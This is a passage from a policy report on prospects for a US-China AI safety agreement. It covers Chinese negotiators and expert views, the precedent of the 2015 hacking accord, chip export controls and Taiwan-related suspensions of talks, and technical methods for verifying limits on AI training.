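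Beijing's willingness to regulate may depend on how well Chinese AI companies are doing. Its leaders felt that China was behind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, they grew more confident and promised new AI laws and policies, according to another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Lu gives a similar explanation for Xi's new emphasis on safety, saying that while Chinese models lagged, officials thought the dangers of the most capable models were distant.

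If Lu is right, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead until China accepts limits could backfire, because a China that fell further behind might care less about restraining its own models. The growth of the gap since the summer would then make an agreement less likely. McGuire could answer that Beijing's interest in its own safety rules is separate from its fear of American AI. Beijing agreed to talks in May, when it trailed by about eight months, which fits either view.

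### Who decides and who negotiates

Xi would have to approve any agreement that constrained China. He leads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A foreign minister or vice-premier cannot bind the military without him, so the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen would need orders from Xi's commission to take effect.

The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva, but the trade team has since taken over. In May, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that China had proposed a dialogue led by Bessent and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes this choice to the frequent and stable channel the trade teams already had. But neither the finance ministry nor He Lifeng's trade team regulates AI. The Cyberspace Administration does, and the industry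 and science ministries handle standards and research.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also reports the American complaint that China sent too many diplomats to Geneva. Part of the explanation is that many of China's leading AI safety researchers work at universities, state laboratories and companies, and the country's AI safety institute is a network of such organizations that has no power to make commitments for the government.

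Beijing also had diplomatic reasons for attending. A former American official recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China's initial response to the Biden administration's proposal for talks was "essentially a cold shoulder". China changed its mind after realizing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. If Beijing attended mainly to show leadership, it had little need to bring engineers.

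The two sides also mean different things by AI safety. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial dialogues, says Chinese officials and industry focus mainly on existing problems such as chip restrictions, model registration, banned content and copyright. The Americans want to discuss catastrophes and the loss of control over future AI agents. China's reported request for technical talks in July suggests that the gap is narrowing, though it may also have been a way to avoid political demands.

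The party congress expected in autumn 2027 could lead China to change its negotiators. He Lifeng will be 72 by then, and party leaders have usually retired if they were 68 or older at a congress, although Xi has made exceptions. Even if he leaves the party leadership, he could keep his government post until the following March. A negotiator who wants to use the relationship between He and Bessent should therefore aim for results before the congress.

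### How Chinese experts read the talks

Chinese scholars welcomed the return of AI talks in May but wanted them to stay narrow. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected the views of several scholars who influence the debate in Beijing but don't speak for the government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggested parallel exercises for AI emergencies and exchanges on testing and terminology.

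Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, and to add detailed rules on assessing risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. Such an agreement would make the promise more useful, since neither government has defined human control.

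Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set stricter conditions. She wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the United States had defined alone. She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects and give developing countries a voice in global rules. Her first condition conflicts with Bessent's plan to write American values into the rules and spread them worldwide.

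Other Fudan researchers found part of Bessent's approach more acceptable. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that by focusing on terrorists and criminals, he shifted attention from the rivalry between the two states to a threat they shared. The researchers also consider chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity.

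Chinese state media have been open to the talks but skeptical of American motives. On June 1, the party newspaper People's Daily welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that by the summer, state media and commentators were saying Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent says China is talking because it is behind, so each side can tell its public that it is negotiating from strength.

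A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the security research center where Xiao and Sun work, criticized Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue and for leaving the United States to propose many of the topics. An American negotiator could respond by asking for a Chinese draft, because Chinese officials would find it easier to defend a text at home if they had written part of it.

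Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent the largest risks are. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of AGI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The Beijing think tank CICIR was more worried, warning in May 2026 that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cited Claude Mythos as a sign of how fast the technology was advancing. CICIR is affiliated with China's main civilian intelligence agency, so its warning probably reached influential officials.

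Polls show that Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In spring 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 23,700 adults online in 32 countries. In China, 83 percent agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample of about 1,000 was more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population. The result suggests that Xi is under less public pressure than American politicians to restrain AI. It does not show that people in China would object if he did, because the question did not mention a slowdown or an agreement.

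### Why Beijing distrusts arms control

China's distrust of arms control is much older than its AI industry. In 1963 it denounced the partial nuclear test ban as an attempt by Washington, Moscow and London to keep their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, long after it had built an arsenal, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, just after finishing its last series of tests. More recently, it has refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

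This history suggests that Beijing is more willing to accept a limit that does not keep it in an inferior position. In AI, it would therefore probably prefer a common ceiling to a freeze that left each country where it stood, while Washington has the opposite interest.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They find it hard to trust an offer of mutual safety from a government that is also tightening chip controls. Others ask why the United States should lead the discussion when it has no comprehensive federal AI law. American participants reply that state laws and existing consumer protection rules already cover AI.

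Inspections add to the suspicion, because some Chinese experts fear that joint tests could let American intelligence learn about Chinese companies and sensitive data. Beijing would probably refuse any inspector who asked to see a model's weights, training data and code. But the same experts recognize that a promise would be hard to check without such access.

Many Chinese observers also doubt that American promises will last. They worry that Congress or a new president could abandon an agreement after China had made concessions, or use China's disclosures under it as evidence of bad behavior. They have good reason to worry, since Trump withdrew in 2018 from the Iran nuclear agreement, which China had also joined. An exchange in stages would reduce this risk, because China could see what the United States did before making all its concessions.

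### Superintelligence or wide use

Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). The national program for this is AI Plus. Robots are a particular priority because China already makes many of the parts. American officials, by contrast, often assume that both countries are racing to build the most powerful AI.

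Chinese leaders' public statements mostly support Chan's view. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI stressed industrial uses and did not mention AGI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. In Shanghai, Xi praised smart devices and intelligent manufacturing. Company leaders are more ambitious. DeepSeek and Alibaba have talked about achieving AGI, and according to a later Tsinghua CISS article, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie had recently discussed it in public.

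The difference affects how much China would lose under a limits agreement. In the race model described earlier, if a government considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, it would match a rival's halt once it put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. If it valued winning half as much, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent. If Beijing cares mainly about wide use of AI, it should accept a limit at a lower perceived risk than a government whose main goal is superintelligence.

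But a government that does not expect superintelligence may not expect a catastrophe from it either. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority may have been well below even the lower threshold. Wide use of AI also requires a lot of compute, so a cap on the number of chips in China's data centers would slow AI Plus as well as frontier research. China could more easily accept a cap on the size of training runs.

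Beijing's priorities could also change. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and wide use partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so China might aim higher when the shortage ends. The government's 2017 AI plan calls for world leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, one month after the three-year window closes. China's current focus on applications makes an agreement on limits easier to imagine, but Beijing might not accept second place indefinitely.

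### Whether Beijing would sign in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an AI agreement because it intends to break it. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. An agreement that slowed the United States would then, in their view, help China catch up. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and would instead deny China chips and chipmaking tools.

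The legal difference applies mainly to agreements that Congress or a regulator turns into American law. No American court would enforce a political commitment such as the incident channel. The difference shows that Beijing could cheat more easily, not that it plans to. As evidence of Beijing's intentions, the paper relies on China's record in trade and on German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. The German case is partly an argument for better enforcement, since Dodge and Hochberg say other governments knew of the violations and did nothing.

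They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations in 2025, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. About four of the attacks succeeded. The case is good evidence that China would use American AI against foreign targets while calling for global rules, but weaker evidence about whether it would comply with an agreement, because countries routinely spy on each other without breaking one.

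MIRI reads China's intentions much more favorably. Its catalogue, dated July 2026, includes the speeches by Xi and Ding, and a 2023 statement by China's UN ambassador that people should keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes prominent Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao warned of "existential risks" from AI, and Yi Zeng signed a 2023 call to pause the largest experiments.

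These statements show that an American proposal to control AI would find sympathetic listeners in China. They don't show whether China would keep an agreement. MIRI, which wants a halt, chose them because they were promising. It quotes Xi on human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he objected to stretching the concept of national security too far. Several of the strongest warnings come from scientists who cannot make commitments for the government.

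### What happened after the 2015 hacking agreement

A promise about technology that Xi made to Obama is a more useful test than China's speeches or Soviet history. In September 2015, they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline. The agreement was a political commitment that did not cover ordinary espionage and included no inspectors or penalties.

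Xi agreed under pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and it was preparing sanctions in the weeks before his visit.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 agreement, and FireEye also credited the American charges, public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganization of the military. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Another security company, CrowdStrike, detected attempts against seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement was announced, starting the next day.

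Chinese hacking may also have fallen less than detected intrusions did, because some of it moved from military units to China's civilian intelligence service and its contractors, who were better at hiding it. The two governments repeated the promise in October 2017, but relations worsened as Trump began his trade war. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he also said attacks had dropped sharply after it. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working for Chinese intelligence in a campaign that had hit at least 45 technology companies. China denied the accusations.

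China seems to have restrained its hacking while it expected hacking to hurt its interests, then returned to it as relations deteriorated and its hackers became harder to catch. The large drop in hacking is hard to explain if Beijing signed only to cheat, and Xi's personal promise would have lasted longer if Chinese leaders' words were a reliable guide.

The wording also left room for evasion. A stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, so a government can say it took the design for defense. An AI agreement would have similar gaps. The 2015 promise, for example, does not settle whether a state-backed company steals a trade secret when it trains its model on answers from a rival's model.

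The 2015 agreement reduced visible hacking for perhaps two or three years. That would be a respectable result for a communication agreement or a modest conduct agreement. A limits agreement would need to hold more firmly, because a country that broke it in secret could keep the lead it gained. If an AI agreement signed in 2027 lasted as long as the 2015 agreement did, it would begin to fail in 2029 or 2030, early in the next American presidency.

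## Dealing with chips, Taiwan and trade

Negotiators can discuss AI safety separately from the other disputes between the two countries, or trade concessions across them. Separate talks are somewhat protected from quarrels over tariffs and Taiwan, but they leave each side with little to offer the other. Trading across disputes could give China a reason to accept rules it would otherwise refuse, though a breakdown in another dispute could then end the AI agreement too.

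The United States has already bargained over export controls, though American officials often say they will not. On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

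### What China can buy and rent

The United States bars sales of its best AI chips to China but allows some sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that can still train advanced models. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

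Since then, Beijing has been the main obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By November, several Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 and had stopped shipping them, but did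 not explain why it had stopped.

These figures are hard to reconcile. An H200 sells for more than $20,000, so $2.4 billion would buy at most about 120,000. The estimate of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. Still, Beijing clearly kept out a large number of chips that Chinese companies wanted.

On November 16, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Linked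 data centers count as one. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses unless the buyer is American-owned.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Xi still met Trump three days after the announcement. Either he valued the summit more than this dispute, or China is saving its response for the talks on the trade truce.

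Washington could loosen the rule as part of a new truce without withdrawing it, because the current truce ends shortly before the rule's deadlines. The truce ends on January 10, 2027. Public comments on the rule close on January 19, and data centers already serving large Chinese customers have until February 17 to get a license.

The administration already seems to weigh chip rules against its wider relationship with China. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Congress could reduce this flexibility. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and a Senate proposal would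 let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China.

### Copying American models

On September 8, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies said the companies hid their requests by sending them through many routes and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026).

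China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, since developers often distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The American complaint about access is stronger, because the agencies say the Chinese companies broke American developers' terms of service.

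The two governments might therefore agree more easily on a rule against disguised accounts than on one against distillation. American companies could partly check compliance from their own records, without inspecting anything in China, but tracing a disguised account to a particular Chinese company would still be difficult.

Copying also makes chip controls less useful as a bargaining tool. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the chip shortage. Chinese developers also do their own research, so an American negotiator should not rely on Bessent's claim that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" while they distill American models. If he were right, an American pause would slow China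 as well, and an agreement on limits would be less risky for the United States than Trump thinks.

### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. China's delegation in Geneva wanted the controls lifted, and the Fudan researchers who see chips as a test of sincerity would probably welcome this deal. Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to China, but it has not asked for a safety promise in return.

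Singer rejects this trade. He argues for talks on the grounds that both countries already have an interest in preventing catastrophic misuse, which implies that neither should need concessions from the other to do so. Harding objects to helping China close the gap in computing power, and warns against giving up lasting advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. China could keep using the chips for years after a promise lapsed. More computing power would also help Chinese companies build the more capable models that the safety measures were supposed to control.

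For the deal to work, Washington would have to believe that it could tell whether China was keeping its promise, and that the promise was worth more than the computing power China gained. Beijing would have to want the chips and expect the supply to last. It has refused to admit most of the H200s, which suggests that it wants them much less than Chinese companies do. It might be more interested in newer chips or chipmaking tools, but Washington is less willing to sell those.

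Washington could offer rented computing power instead. Under the November rule, it could license data centers outside China to serve Chinese companies for six months at a time, and renew the licenses if China had complied with the agreement. The United States could stop the service after a breach, whereas it could not recover chips it had sold. But Beijing might refuse the offer because Washington could cut off the service. Harding cites a July report that a deal to sell Boeing aircraft to China was "falling apart" because China feared relying on support that Washington could later restrict.

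How much negotiators need such a trade depends on the agreement. Incident alerts and a loose rule on military decisions should not require one. China might want something in return for a conduct agreement that kept some of its open-weight models off the market. In a limits agreement, the two sides could hardly avoid discussing export controls, because those controls and a cap on compute apply to the same chips. A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, for example, would be about 67 times what Alibaba is estimated to have used to train Qwen3-Max. China could reasonably ask why the United States should restrict its access to chips when its training runs were so far below a ceiling both had accepted.

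### Whose leverage lasts longer

China is already reducing its dependence on American chips. According to *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026), DeepSeek announced in April that it would move to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, six days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang called that outcome "horrible" for the United States.

In September 2025, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips would come out in 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. It gave their speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trillion operations per second. The H200's speed is about 2,000, and that of Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the start of 2025, is about 4,500. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will roughly match the H200 in speed in late 2027 and still be slightly behind the B200 a year later.

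To end the shortage, China has to make enough chips as well as faster ones. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Harding quotes a forecast that the shortage will end by September 2029 at the latest, which fits Huawei's schedule if production also grows quickly. An offer of H200s is therefore worth little now and may be worth almost nothing by 2028, while newer chips could remain attractive for most of the three-year window.

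China's hold on rare earths will probably last longer. It mines about 60 percent of the world's supply, refines about 90 percent and makes more than 90 percent of the strongest magnets, which go into cars, missiles and fighter jets. After China imposed earlier controls in April 2025, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. The American company MP Materials plans to open a magnet plant in 2028 with Pentagon support, which would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, compared with the more than 200,000 tonnes China makes.

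So Washington has more reason than Beijing to bargain early. Chinese negotiators presumably know this and may delay any deal involving chips until the American offer is more generous or they no longer need it.

### Taiwan and the trade truce

Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to Harding. The delay may have helped the talks with Beijing, but if Trump approves the package after treating it as a bargaining chip, Beijing may think he has broken an understanding and suspend other talks.

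China has suspended contact with the United States before, most extensively after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On August 5, China canceled or suspended eight kinds of contact. The table includes five of them, along with three other cases.

| Cause | What stopped | When it resumed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arms sale to Taiwan, January 2010 | Military talks | October 2010 | 8 months |
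| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Defense policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Cooperation against drugs | January 2024 | 18 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Talks on military safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Chinese balloon over the US, February 2023 | US secretary of state's trip to Beijing | June 2023 | 4 months |
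| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 | At least 6 months |

Washington postponed the trip in 2023, while Beijing stopped the other contacts. The military channels stayed shut longest, even though they existed to prevent accidents from becoming wars. Beijing has often treated such channels as a favor to Washington that it can withdraw. The arms control talks are the closest parallel to the AI dialogue, because they too were new and dealt with a shared danger. China suspended them after one session. Yet four months later in Lima, Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons, so a simple conduct agreement does not depend on a working dialogue.

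A long suspension could destroy an agreement on limits. In the earlier example, complying was worthwhile only if each side could catch cheating within six quarters, or 18 months. If inspections had stopped for as long as the maritime safety talks did, a cheater would have had 20 months without them.

Trade quarrels have been shorter but can escalate faster. The day after China announced its rare earth controls in October 2025, Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and said he saw no reason to meet Xi. They met less than three weeks later. A similar quarrel in January could halt the AI dialogue too, because the same officials handle both. The truce extension agreed in September was short (CNA, *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington*, 2026). The meeting in Shenzhen produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin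 Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

### Keeping an AI channel open in a crisis

The two governments should separate the incident channel from the AI dialogue. Ministers could then postpone a dialogue session to show anger while duty officers with technical training kept exchanging alerts. Russia did something similar in February 2023, when it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

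An alert should also be useful if nobody replies. China's defense minister made a telephone line useless in 2023 by declining a call, but a written message to a staffed office could still convey what had happened, which systems were affected and what the sender was doing to stop it. Frequent test messages would show whether the line worked and make a suspension obvious at once. Operators test the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour.

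These arrangements would make a suspension less likely but could not prevent one. Beijing is more likely to keep a channel open if closing it would hurt China. On August 26, 2022, three weeks after China cut off the military talks, it agreed to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. It had resisted for more than a decade, but those companies now risked removal from the stock exchanges under an American law.

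An AI agreement could offer the same kind of incentive by making a benefit, such as licenses for rented computing power, depend on continued inspections. But a crisis over Taiwan could then end the exchange, since an American president would find it hard to keep supplying computing power to a country that was threatening the island. The incident channel should carry no such conditions, and the two sides have until Taiwan's election in January 2028, the next obvious test, to get it working.

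## Checking compliance

A communication agreement doesn't need verification, because the burden of inspecting data centers to check whether a government had hidden an accident would far outweigh the value of the alerts. Among conduct agreements, the Lima promise on nuclear weapons also has no verification, and checking a rule about open-weight models only requires downloading and testing them. Compulsory tests for closed models need more verification. A limits agreement needs the most, because each side has to detect a secret training run early enough that the cheater gains nothing from it.

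### What inspectors have to establish

Two reports cover most of the known methods for checking compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to introduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) doesn't estimate times, but explains in more detail how the methods could work together.

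Suppose a country declares a data center with 100,000 AI chips and says they only run a chatbot. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors would have to establish that the chips really ran the chatbot, that the agreement permits it, that the chips ran no other large job, and that the country has no undeclared data center. A country that wanted to cheat would violate whichever condition was hardest to check, so even perfect monitoring of declared chips is worth little if the country can hide others.

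The years in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long it would take to design and deploy each method. The estimates, made in November 2024, assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is close to that today.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets at risk | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
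| Chip registry and counts | Missing declared chips | Location and size of data centers | Under 1 |
| Remote location checks | Chips in the wrong place | Each chip's rough location | 2–4 |
| Guarded entrances and exits at data centers | Chips that someone adds or removes | Equipment and layout | Under 2 |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Prevents most large training runs | Network layout | Under 1 |
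| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Models and data in the traffic | No estimate |
| Power sensors and similar devices | Work unlike the approved work | Code, while inspectors record a baseline | Under 2 |
| Re-running samples of logged work | False records | Models, data and code | 1–5 |
| Secure devices on or beside chips | False claims about what a chip ran | Models, data and code, if the device is insecure | 2–5 |
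| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever else staff reveal | Under 1 |
| Satellite images | Large data centers | Outward appearance of sites | Under 1 |

### Counting and locating chips

Counting chips takes no new technology. Each country would list its AI data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the identity of a random sample of the chips, and install cameras to show whether anyone moved them. This would reveal where the data centers are, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

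New chips are easier to track than old ones because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data center. American inspectors would also have to count Huawei's chips inside Chinese factories.

Remote checks could replace some visits. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If the reply takes no more than 5 milliseconds to come back, the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server, because light travels 1,500 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. The method fails if someone extracts the key, since another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

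*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, and delay-based location checks as new but not invasive. The paper also suggests that export enforcement could be a trial run for later AI agreements.

American concern about smuggling is already pushing location checks forward. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement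 Chip Tracking*, 2026). Around December 1, Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

These steps would give negotiators a tested tool, but China associates it with American export controls. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, partly because American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Beijing would probably want a design that its own engineers had examined.

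### How large a hidden training run would be

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, might run at 40 percent of that speed in practice. The number of chips needed is

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same run would need about 7,100 of them. In 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed, the run would need about 14,300. A country that spread the run over a year instead of 90 days would need about a quarter as many chips.

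| Size of run | H100, 90 days | B200 in 8-bit, 90 days | B200 in 8-bit, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 71 | 18 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 7,100 | 1,800 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 71,000 | 18,000 |

Satellites would probably find the 32,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In a test it cites, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The 32,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, the 7,100 B200s about 13, and the 1,800 B200s about 3, which is not unusual for a factory or a large hospital.

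Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though a site near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their detection limit is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also calculate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner.

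A hidden run of this size could matter a great deal, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute. A country with methods as good as Anthropic's could train a frontier model on the 7,100 chips, though it would need more chips for the experiments that come before the final run.

A stricter cap is also harder to enforce against hidden chips. A run just above the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty would take only nine servers with eight B200s each, which could fit in one room. The draft would therefore monitor even very small clusters.

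### Monitoring declared data centers

The simplest way to show that chips are not training a model is to unplug them. Inspectors could confirm this from outside by measuring the site's power supply, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange it in less than a year. But unplugging the chips would shut down the AI services that people and companies rely on, so it suits an emergency pause better than a lasting agreement.

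Slowing the links between groups of chips would hinder conventional large-scale training while letting most AI services continue. This kind of training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange updates to the model, while a chatbot can answer a question using a few dozen. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of about 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They would check the cables and install cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, although it could interfere with services that handle images or video.

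But their report focuses on pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress in AI, spends a large part of its compute generating answers, much as a chatbot does, so slow links would probably restrict it less than pretraining.

Network taps are devices that record the traffic between chips or at the edge of a data center. Inspectors compare the records with the declared work. Taps at the edge are easier to build. Baker and colleagues say that recording all traffic between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the hardware around them. China and the United States would also each need to be sure that the other's taps were not spying devices.

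Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps that keep only a short mathematical fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data center. An inspector could later ask for the original data from a chosen moment, and the operator could not substitute other data without changing the fingerprint. A secure facility would then check the data without passing it on. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A version fit for use between rival states would take longer, because each side would want to try to break it before relying on it.

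### Reading a chip's power use

Power sensors reveal much less than network taps. To use one, an inspector first records a chip's power use while it does approved work, then looks for departures from that pattern. The inspector has to see the code during the first recording to confirm that the chip is doing what the operator says.

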